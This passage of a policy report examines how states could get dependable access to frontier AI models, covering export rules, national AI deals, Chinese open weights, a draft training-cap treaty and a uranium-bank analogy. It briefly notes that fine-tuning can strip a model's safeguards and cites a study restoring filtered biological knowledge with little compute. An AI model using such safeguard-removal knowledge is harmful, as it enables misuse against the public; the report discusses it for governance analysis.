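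Vetting also protects against people using a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. When a developer publishes a model, a skilled team can remove its safeguards once and publish the altered version for everyone, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out. If the supplier instead sends the model to one ministry, outsiders can do this only after a leak. LLaMA leaked within a week, which suggests that a model sent to many approved recipients would not stay private for long.

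The supplier can extend access in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, cited the risk of misuse when it released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It says it let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings before opening broader access and an API, then published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. The same order makes sense for a distilled model because the supplier can still change its mind until it sends the weights.

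Toh and Jain propose three tiers. In the lowest, they would publish the weights of small or distilled models for education. Models in the middle tier could be open or available only to registered users. When deciding how broadly to share a model, they would consider whether its safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. Few models have convincingly passed that test, so applying it strictly would keep many middle-tier models off public download sites.

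### What a watermark can and cannot do

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps identify a model or its outputs. Some watermarks slightly change how the software chooses each word, so anyone who runs the model can switch them off by using different software. To identify a copied model, suppliers therefore need a mark in the weights. They can add a faint pattern to them or, as in OML 1.0, train the model to give secret answers to secret questions.

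A watermark can distinguish individual copies as well as models. If a supplier gave each recipient a differently marked copy and one appeared online, the mark could show whose copy had leaked. That should make recipients more careful. The mark wouldn't prove that the recipient leaked the copy deliberately, since someone could have stolen it.

The watermark doesn't stop the model from running, and a determined holder may be able to remove it. Fine-tuning can weaken it, and a model distilled from the copy would have new weights without the original pattern. Even without a watermark, researchers can sometimes use statistical tests to tell whether two models share an ancestor. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that both still make anonymous misuse harder.

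### What the recipient keeps

The recipient keeps the model whatever happens to its relations with the supplier. The June 2026 suspension would not have affected it. Any version the recipient has fine-tuned will also keep working because the recipient has the base model, which it would lack if it had only exported an adapter from a hosted service.

The recipient also takes on the supplier's maintenance work. Each time the supplier corrects a flaw, the recipient has to install the new version, test it and perhaps repeat its fine-tuning. If the supplier stops providing corrections, the recipient needs engineers who can make their own. A country that can't afford them may have a permanent copy of a model that becomes steadily less suitable for important work.

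### How far do open models lag the frontier?

Before accepting restrictions in return for a distilled model, a recipient should compare it with the models it can download for free. Casper and colleagues put open models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The gap in general ability looked smaller by July 2026, when Kimi K3 ranked close behind the leading closed models. But OpenAI and Google were selling newer generations by November, and a model with a similar overall score can still be far behind in a particular skill. The lag depends on the task and on whether "the frontier" includes models that most customers can't use, such as Mythos Preview.

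Some recipients couldn't run a model as large as Kimi K3, but a distilled model may fit on one GPU. The distilled model therefore needs to beat the open models they could run on the same hardware.

A distilled model that is much better than a free one is more valuable to the recipient but may also give people new ways to cause harm, while one that is no better adds little benefit or danger. A supplier can partly avoid this conflict by improving abilities that are useful but not especially dangerous, such as understanding a neglected language or filling in local government forms.

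### Independence against control

The case for open weights rests partly on independence. Chatham House argues that countries can adapt several open models to their own languages and rules without relying on one supplier. This requires engineers who can make the models work together, so it suits countries like Japan and Singapore better than countries with few specialists. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that open weights let organisations keep sensitive data on site and let outside researchers look for flaws. Z.AI has an interest in this argument because it publishes open models, but that doesn't change the benefits.

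Evidence about the wider economic benefits is weaker. Özcan and colleagues mention nearly 150,000 public generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. That is a lot of activity, but many of the projects may have few users, and not all of them need open weights.

The case for restricting weights is strongest for models that could help someone cause mass harm. Toh and Jain point out that a safety test applies only to the version the developer tested, and that anyone can alter a published model. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that a flaw in one popular model can spread to all the products built on it.

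Much of the disagreement depends on what people compare a new model with. Supporters of release can ask how much more harm it makes possible than existing tools do. That is reasonable for one model, but small increases can add up over many releases, and each new model makes the next one look less unusual.

Concordia AI and Z.AI would also consider how well the receiving society can protect itself, for example through secure computer systems and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This criterion is less helpful for choosing a recipient country, because attackers can use leaked weights against any country, including those with much weaker defences.

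### Imitation without permission

A supplier that withholds a small model cannot entirely prevent a recipient from training one on the large model's answers, though the imitation may be poor, especially if the recipient has few answers.

Distillation with permission gives the supplier more control. It can remove dangerous knowledge from the teacher, choose the training text, test the student and mark each copy. If a recipient makes an imitation in secret, the supplier can do none of this and may not know the model exists. Lee's results suggest that an imitation learns much less of what doesn't appear in the teacher's outputs, so strong safeguards on the hosted model could limit what it picks up. But the recipient can then train the imitation on its own data.

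An agreement should state whether the recipient may train other models on the answers it receives, whether it may share those models, and how the supplier can raise a suspected breach. The recipient will want a chance to respond before it loses access, because heavy use by thousands of officials can look like an attempt to copy the model.

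## What do export rules and national AI deals allow so far?

A supplier that sends a model's weights abroad, even for a small distilled model, has to obey its own country's export law. American law matters most because American companies own most of the leading closed models. As of late 2026, the United States has no export control specifically for weights, though it nearly introduced one in 2025. Its AI deals with other countries mainly cover chips and data centres.

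### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, which runs American export controls, wanted companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most capable closed models to any country. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a measure the bureau chose because training computation is a rough guide to a model's ability. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first export control on model weights.

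The bureau would normally have approved exports to 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Companies based in those countries or the United States could have received weights without a licence, at home or in most other countries, if they met certain security standards. The bureau would normally have refused exports to everyone else, because it feared a terrorist group might get a copy of the weights.

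The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a developer in the Gulf could not have avoided it by training a model on its own Nvidia GPUs.

The bureau exempted open weights, partly because they help small firms and safety researchers. It let users fine-tune them with at least 2 × 10^25 further operations. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a licence. By the summer of 2026, with Kimi K3 so close to the leading models, the rule might have covered only a few closed models.

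The rule would have restricted some of the options between hosted access and raw compute much more than others. It would not have covered a fine-tuning service, because the weights never leave the supplier's servers, and a distilled model would probably have been too small to be covered. AWS could probably have installed Claude on its own machines in a Brazilian data centre, since the exception covered American companies abroad. But if a Brazilian ministry had wanted to own a sealed server, the supplier would have needed a licence that the bureau normally refused. A supplier using a Swiss escrow custodian would have had the same problem, because Switzerland was not among the 18 allies.

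No company ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed it, including the category for model weights (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

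Suppliers can now send model weights abroad more freely than the 2025 rule would have allowed, but they can't count on that lasting. General restrictions on embargoed countries, military uses and blacklisted organisations still apply. The US government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the letter never appeared in the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations, and reportedly relied on controls on military-intelligence uses. Those controls are separate from the weights category, so removing that category would not prevent another such letter.

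### Sending weights, offering a service and employing a foreigner

American law treats three ways of giving an Indian engineer access to a closed American model as different acts. The supplier could send the weights to her in Bangalore, let her use the model there through an API, or let her open the weights in an office in California.

Sending her the weights is an export. The supplier may need a licence, depending on what the file contains, where it is going and who will use it.

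Giving a user API access to a model has traditionally not counted as an export, because the supplier keeps the model and sends only its answers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity was also outside its rules, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The 2025 rule would have added no restrictions on applications or APIs. The bureau wanted other countries to be able to use the most advanced models while the weights were stored securely.

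Letting the engineer open the weights in California can count as a "deemed export", because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The 2025 rule made an exception for people employed by companies based in the United States or the 18 allies. She could therefore have worked with the weights as an Anthropic employee, but if she were visiting as an employee of an Indian company, Anthropic would have needed a licence.

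| | January 2025 rule, never enforced | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending closed frontier weights abroad | Licence or exception required from 10^26 training operations | No control specific to weights |
| Use through an API | No new restriction | No general restriction, but limits on computing power that foreign data centres provide to Chinese and some other companies |
| Foreign national opening the weights in the United States | Licence required, except for employees of American and allied companies | No control specific to weights |

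The June letter required a licence before Anthropic could make the two models available to any foreign person, regardless of these distinctions, so even a foreign engineer who only typed questions into Fable 5 lost access. Because the government did not publish the letter, outside lawyers can't examine its justification for treating use of a model like an export.

### Remote computing under the November rule

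The November 2026 rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips from renting them in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send these chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide too much computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. The 2025 rule would have allowed most countries 790 million units, which Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts at about 50,000 H100 GPUs. At that ratio, 12 million units is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. That is far too few for frontier training but enough to run a large model for many users.

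The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts providing more computing power than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a US licence, even if it bought the chips years ago. A centre that already does so has until about 17 February 2027 to get one. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also counts computing power that a data centre's customers use to train or provide models for Chinese companies. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has legal authority for all of this, because Congress has not passed a bill the bureau supported for the purpose.

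Most recipients will notice the separate rules on shipping chips more. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. A sealed machine contains such chips, so its supplier may need a licence to ship it even though no export control covers the weights themselves. If a Brazilian company wanted to own a server running Gemini, the exporter would probably need a licence. AWS could probably install its own machines in the same building without one, though the chip supplier would have to send monthly reports to the bureau.

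### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department runs the programme, which promotes "full-stack" packages that groups of companies put together. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the stack includes energy infrastructure, data centres, chips, data, models and applications.

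So far the programme consists mostly of plans. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026, and in August GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) still described it as in its inception phase. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, announced new financing at a summit in India earlier in the year, including through the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank. He also announced a "tech corps" to help countries use AI in public services and a scheme to combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology, the Atlantic Council reports.

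A full-stack package could put the weights in a local data centre that an American company runs, keep them in the United States and give the recipient remote access, or supply open models for the recipient's own chips. Lawfare reports that Kratsios told Congress the packages would be "modular" and would help countries build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". His office also listed data privacy and technical customisation among the things partners should expect. A local data centre and a fine-tuning service could provide both without giving the recipient any weights.

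The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that the programme favour American-run cloud services, hosted in the recipient's country or elsewhere, for countries that are not close allies. The institute expects these services to be quicker to set up, more secure and better at keeping customers than hardware sales alone. If they do keep customers better, they will also be harder for a country to leave. The American operator could keep control of the weights even if the machines were in the recipient's capital, much as AWS does in its AI Factories.

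The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, proposes concentrating the programme on treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. It warns that companies left to themselves will favour profitable customers over strategically important ones, and may sell chips for national projects that are unlikely to succeed. It therefore recommends that the government help exporters form groups, address concerns about sovereignty through diplomacy, and help finance projects in countries where capital is scarce. The aim is to make American technology the standard before China can offer a credible alternative. Because the United States wants undecided countries as customers, they should have some bargaining power.

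Neither the programme nor this proposal has yet produced public security standards for weights held abroad. The 2025 rule would have required such standards from January 2026, but that requirement was dropped with the rest of the rule. For now, suppliers set the conditions in their own contracts, as Anthropic did before AWS installed Claude in customers' data centres.

The programme's critics worry about dependence. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argued that full-stack packages would tie allies to American technology without offering them much in return. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, responded to such concerns by arguing that sovereignty should mean "continuity under crisis" rather than control over where a system is located, and that American companies could provide more resilient services than domestic ones. The June suspension made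 CNAS's position harder to defend. According to the National Law Review, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at that month's G7 summit that if the United States could turn off models overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies relying on them.

### Three deals and what they promise

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it. The cluster would allow a great deal of inference in the UAE, but the operators would not have to share the model weights.

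The terms for the chips are clearer because they are in American licences and regulations. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that recent licences for Nvidia and Cerebras chips required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The publication calculated that the same terms would double the cost of chips for other countries. That overstates the cost, since the buyer would own an investment that might make a profit.

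In July 2026 the bureau eased export controls for the UAE, citing its status as a US Major Defense Partner (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, no longer needed licences for AI chips. According to the National Law Review, the exemption covers only recipients that the bureau approves by name. The November rule similarly requires a licence for advanced chips sent to the UAE unless everyone involved in the transaction has prior approval. These are American regulations, so the United States can change them without Emirati consent.

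OpenAI for Countries, a general offer to governments also launched in May 2025, includes versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and needs, as well as help with building local data centres. Each country negotiates its own deal. Leicht judged in early 2026 that most of the data-centre projects were too limited to supply AI to a whole economy. An adapted ChatGPT may suit a country better, but the country still receives it only as a service.

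The UK and US governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding, in September 2025. They promised to cooperate on AI and other technologies, but the deal does not oblige any developer to supply Britain with a model. The agreement has stalled. Leicht considers it the closest to what importers need, which is a combination of dedicated projects, more cloud data centres and remote use of models hosted abroad.

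| | Stargate UAE and the chip rules | OpenAI for Countries | UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Company announcement for the cluster; US licences and regulations for the chips | Company offer, then a separate deal with each country | Signed government memorandum |
| What does the recipient get? | Chips and local inference | Varies; may include local data centres | Cooperation on technology |
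| Can it customise a model? | The chip rules do not provide for this | Adapted versions of ChatGPT | No guarantee |
| Does it get future models? | The chip rules do not promise any | Depends on the contract | No guarantee |
| Who can end it? | The US government for chips; the operators for models | OpenAI, within its contract, or the US government | Either government |
| Latest known status | Approved recipients still exempt from chip licences in November 2026 | Most data-centre projects limited in scope in early 2026, according to Leicht | Stalled in early 2026, according to Leicht |

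Other recent agreements are even further from guaranteeing partner countries a model. The Atlantic Council describes an American partnership with India as focusing on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure. The Pax Silica declaration, which 24 governments have joined, concerns secure supply chains for AI (Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*).

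### China's open models

China's main offer is models that governments can use without an agreement. Developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI publish their weights, so any government with suitable hardware can download a model, retrain it and keep it. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

The models are good enough to make this a serious alternative. The National Law Review reports that US government evaluators found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

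Many developers have already chosen Chinese models. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter's traffic is a poor guide to the whole market, because large customers of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic often buy from those companies directly. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over a billion times, and about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on them.

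A government that downloads one of these models has no guarantee that the developer will release later ones. Leicht doubts that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models once other countries depend on them. He argues that American developers also have a reason to hold back, because it is hard to earn enough money from a very capable model after giving it away.

Open weights don't remove bias either. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warns that censorship affects downloadable Chinese models as well as hosted ones, and that a model could present China favourably in subtle ways. A recipient can retrain a model that refuses to discuss a historical event, but may not notice a slight slant across thousands of school lessons.

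The recipient also needs chips, which may bring it back under American rules. When the bureau withdrew the 2025 rule, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and warned about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. The warning wasn't a general ban on running Kimi K3 on an Nvidia server, but a ministry that relies on American hardware would be wise to get legal advice before building a national service around a Chinese model.

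The United States also wants to offer open models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged American developers to publish them, partly because many governments have sensitive data that they can't send to a closed model's supplier. CNAS sees a dilemma, since open models can spread American influence, but many foreign buyers want them so that they don't depend on one supplier.

### Which options are in use between states?

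Downloadable weights are the only option between hosted access and raw compute that countries already use widely across borders. Some of the models released this way are distilled, and others are large models. Countries get them because developers publish them for everyone, not because one state has promised another a model.

Fine-tuning services and sealed machines are on sale to foreign customers, including government bodies where the supplier and export rules allow it. These are commercial purchases, and none of the three deals is known to guarantee access to either. The closest official commitment is the White House's statement that partners should expect "technical customization", which doesn't specify which models they could adapt or for how long.

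Some legal rules make the use of American chips depend on continuing permission, but there is not yet a technical lock that does this for models. In the UAE, only approved recipients may have the chips, and a data centre that uses American chips needs new permission when it changes customers. In March 2026, the Commerce Department also proposed inspections for large chip buyers. The chips keep working if the owner breaks such conditions, so the United States has to discover the breach and then impose penalties or withhold further supplies.

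No public agreement between states appears to place frontier weights in escrow. Under their known terms, none of the three deals entitles the recipient to a model if its access ends.

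## What would guaranteed access require under an agreement that caps training?

An agreement that capped training would prevent anyone from legally replacing today's frontier models. The states that own these models could keep using them, while other states would have promised never to train an equivalent. Those other states would reasonably want something in return, most obviously lasting use of the existing models.

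Researchers have proposed this kind of exchange in general terms. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to compliance with safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines economic redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

A cap would also make a frontier model hold its value longer. Today a state that loses access to a closed model can expect an open one of similar quality within about a year. Under a cap, nobody could train that open model, so a state without the best closed model might have to use a weaker one for decades. Weights in escrow would keep their value for the same reason, so escrow would be a stronger deterrent than it is now.

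### What the MIRI draft restricts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough at the time to agree to this.

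The draft measures training in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and has three thresholds.

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the training run in advance and let the coalition's technical staff examine its code and data. It can start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved in writing.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
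- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, except where the coalition makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

Many existing models already exceed the highest threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is twenty times the draft's limit for new models.

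People could keep using these older models. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop them because many of the weights are public, but think inspectors could prevent large modifications. Without the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, a state could add almost 10^24 FLOP of new training to a powerful old model.

The draft promises much less about access than about limits. Member states could own AI chips, trade them with each other and run existing models under supervision. But none of the fifteen articles obliges a company or state to let others use its model. When the coalition tests a newly trained model, other members get access to it only if the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues mention API access mainly as something the coalition could deny to states that refuse to join. A country with no frontier model would therefore give up the right to train one and receive, at most, permission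 to run whatever it could download or buy.

### How much customisation fits under the thresholds?

As a formula, the rough rule of six operations per parameter for each token is

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. To process one token, a model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many large models use just some of their weights for each token.

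If a recipient fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on one billion tokens, the job takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP. With 100 billion tokens, it takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the larger job needs 1.5 × 10^8 seconds on one chip, or about 42,000 chip-hours.

| Training of a model with 100 billion active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
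|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 50 million | 3 × 10^19 | 21 | No approval needed |
| Fine-tuning on a very large set of examples | 1 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 417 | No approval needed |
| Largest job without approval | 17 billion | 10^22 | 6,900 | Upper limit for unmonitored training |
| Continued pretraining on a national collection of texts | 100 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 | Both inspectors must approve |
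| Largest job on a model older than the agreement | 167 billion | 10^23 | 69,000 | Upper limit for further training |
| Largest new model | 1.7 trillion | 10^24 | 694,000 | Upper limit for any training |

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limits, so a health ministry could adapt a model to its own forms and categories hundreds of times without asking permission.

The rules would matter more to a country that wanted to teach a model a neglected language. Training a model of this size on even the 20 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly over the threshold for approval. The country would have to let foreign officials examine its training data, and either inspector could refuse approval. For example, a Japanese project to improve a model's Japanese would need a Chinese official's approval. An agreement that promised useful access would therefore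 have to specify the grounds for refusal and a deadline for the decision.

A recipient with a smaller model could train on more tokens before it needed approval, up to 167 billion for a model with 10 billion active parameters. A supplier could also still distil an old frontier model into a new one, provided the coalition has put distillation on its list of permitted techniques. The limit of 10^24 FLOP allows about 3.3 trillion tokens of training for a student model with 50 billion parameters. But training a new 100-billion-parameter model on one of the largest known datasets, with 15 trillion tokens, would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit.

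The limits may also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They would ban most research that reduces it but expect some progress anyway, so they let the head of the technical body change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. A lower limit could make a country's long training job illegal when it was half finished. A guarantee of access could protect jobs that inspectors had already approved, unless they found a specific danger in a job.

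Scher and colleagues chose these thresholds to prevent superintelligence, and none of them does much to prevent misuse. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biological knowledge to a filtered model, the training took roughly 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/800 of the amount that needs approval. An agreement that also spread access to strong models would need separate safeguards against misuse, such as testing each tuned version before anyone uses it.

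### Why inspectors must check chips meant for inference

A state might reasonably ask for its own chips so that it can run a shared model without depending on a foreign data centre, but the same chips can also be used to train a model.

A national reserve of 1,000 chips running the same model would produce 200,000 tokens a second, or about 1,700 tokens a day for each person in a country of 10 million. This assumes that each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations and that the chips run at a tenth of their training speed, since chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. If the state used the reserve for training instead, it would reach 10^23 FLOP in three days and 10^24 in 29.

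Scher and colleagues would require states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, open to inspection. They calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. At that speed, the chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Someone with a small unmonitored group of chips could therefore modify an old open model far more than the rules allow, but could not quickly train a large new one.

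Slow cables between groups of chips are one way to permit inference but not large-scale training inside a declared facility. Training requires the chips to keep exchanging weight updates, whereas a small group can answer inference requests on its own. The recipient could still do modest fine-tuning. A one-billion-token job would take just over two days on eight chips, so it could run on a single server, at least with low-rank adapters.

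Slow cables may become less effective as engineers learn to train models across distant sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore add cameras, power measurements and inspectors. The inspectors could also rerun some declared jobs to check that the operator described them honestly, but this might reveal the recipient's prompts. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks, which other members might consider unfair.

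If the technical body decides that its verification methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. A state that bought chips to avoid a cut-off could then lose its service even if it had followed every rule. To make access dependable, the agreement could give such a state hosted access to the same models until inspectors approved its facility again.

### Can access be both revocable and dependable?

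Access can be guaranteed and still let suppliers stop misuse quickly, as long as nobody can quickly cut off a whole country's access. An agreement would have to name the acceptable reasons for a cut-off, who can order one, and the delay before it takes effect. It would also need to specify the number of tokens, the price and the speed, because a bare right of access deals only with a complete cut-off and not with the other two risks Leicht described, rising prices and throttled supply.

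The designs below behave differently when a supplier's government orders a sudden cut-off, as in June 2026, and when the recipient really is misusing the model.

| Design | Sudden order from the supplier's government | Misuse by the recipient's government |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' notice | Service continues if the supplier's government respects the notice | Could continue for a year unless the supplier may block particular uses at once |
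| Renewal by default | Keys already delivered keep working | The same keys keep working |
| Joint vote on withdrawal | Illegal without other members' votes, but still possible | The recipient's allies may block a cut-off |
| Several suppliers | Little harm if the others answer to different governments | All of the suppliers have to act |
| Local reserve capacity | Essential services continue | The supplier may be unable to stop it |
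| Mutual leverage | Fear of retaliation may prevent the order | Fear of retaliation may also prevent a justified cut-off |

Scher and colleagues would require a state leaving their agreement to give 12 months' notice and to use that time to destroy its larger groups of chips or hand them over. Similar notice before access ended would give a hospital time to choose and test another model. The supplier could still close a hacker's account or block one kind of request immediately. The agreement would need to stop the supplier from widening such a block until the service was useless, for example by limiting the share of ordinary test requests that the model may refuse.

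A government can ignore a notice period that exists only in the text of an agreement. If the model runs on the recipient's machines under expiring licences, the parties can build the notice period into the licence keys. The recipient might start with twelve monthly keys and automatically receive another each month unless the members voted to stop. After such a vote, the recipient could keep running the model for a year, even if it was misusing it.

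In joint decisions, the default when members disagree may matter more than who has a vote. Under the MIRI draft, the council can act only if the United States and China agree. If access continued unless the council ended it, either country could protect an ally that was misusing a model. If access instead required the council's yearly approval, either could cut off the other's allies by withholding it. Letting more members vote would reduce both problems, though a supplier's government could still give orders to companies on its territory.

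Buying from several suppliers helps only if they are unlikely to stop at the same time. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 1 in 20 chance of cutting off a recipient in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1 in 400 if their decisions are independent, but it may be close to 1 in 20 if the same government controls both. An agreement led by the United States and China could make this worse for everyone else. A country that now plays the two against each other would face two suppliers that share a council and an interest in enforcing its decisions.

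Local reserve capacity, perhaps running open weights or a sealed copy of a better model, could keep hospitals, tax offices and emergency services working while other users waited. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stronger version, based on proposed secure devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips. The owner of a leading model could irrevocably load it onto other states' devices, perhaps for a market price, and those states could use it in complete privacy. This would be an excellent guarantee for the recipients, but if the model proved more dangerous than expected, the rules already in the devices would be the only protection. States with more chips would also get more work out of the same model.

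Under mutual leverage, each side can hurt the other for breaking its promise. Under one scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licences. Scher and colleagues mention similar options for discouraging withdrawal, including kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. These arrangements suit states with a lot of computing power to lose. But they could turn a local dispute into a much larger one, and a hacker who took over a kill switch could do enormous damage.

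Most small states have little AI computing for others to depend on, but some countries have leverage through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to withhold supplies if they lost access to a model. Kenya or Peru could not, so a treaty that relied on leverage alone would protect the countries that already had the most bargaining power.

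### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Nuclear fuel offers a working precedent for assured supply. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. A plant that produces it can also enrich uranium further for bombs, so other governments would prefer a country to buy its fuel rather than make it. In 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that states contribute nuclear material to an international store (Arms Control Association, 2015).

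The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a bank of 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors gave $150 million to set up the bank and run it for at least ten years, according to the IAEA. The Diplomat (2019) explains that confidence in the supply should discourage countries from developing their own enrichment.

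A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant and the state can't get fuel on the market or from another government. The state must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved inspection issues before the agency's board, and the IAEA must have found that the state has not diverted declared nuclear material. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria, which the board approved in advance. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking and may use the uranium only as reactor fuel. It can't enrich the uranium further or pass it on unless the agency agrees.

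Two features of the fuel bank would be worth copying. The bank has already bought and stored the fuel, so a supplier can't stop a delivery by refusing to sell. And a state can lose its right to buy by breaking the inspection rules, but not simply by quarrelling with a supplier.

A model bank could store frontier AI models and run them on its own chips in a neutral country. A state that lost its normal service would send requests to the bank and receive answers, without getting the weights. Because the bank would have its own chips, it could start answering requests at once.

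Nobody had requested fuel from the uranium bank since it began operating in December 2019, the plant said, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That may be because the ordinary market worked well, but it remains unclear whether the bank would deliver quickly in a serious political dispute.

The comparison with AI also fails in several ways.

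- A reactor uses up its fuel, so a mistaken delivery has a limited effect. Weights never run out, which is a good reason for an AI bank to supply answers only.
- Power plants usually refuel every one to two years, which gives officials time to consider a request. A hospital that relies on a hosted model may need a replacement within minutes.
- Uranium of the same specification from another supplier will do the same job. A different AI model may behave differently, so users would have to test the bank's model with their own software in advance.
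- Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers. They can't count secret copies of a file.
- Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it. A frontier model may be able to help with an attack as soon as someone removes its safeguards.

The legal position is different too. The IAEA stresses that its uranium bank doesn't affect a state's right to develop its own nuclear fuel facilities, so a country that stops trusting the bank can start building an enrichment plant if its other commitments allow it. A training cap would take away the equivalent right, so states that accepted one would need a stronger guarantee than the bank provides. A store that could serve only a few customers for a few months would not be enough.

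### Is access enough without a say in development?

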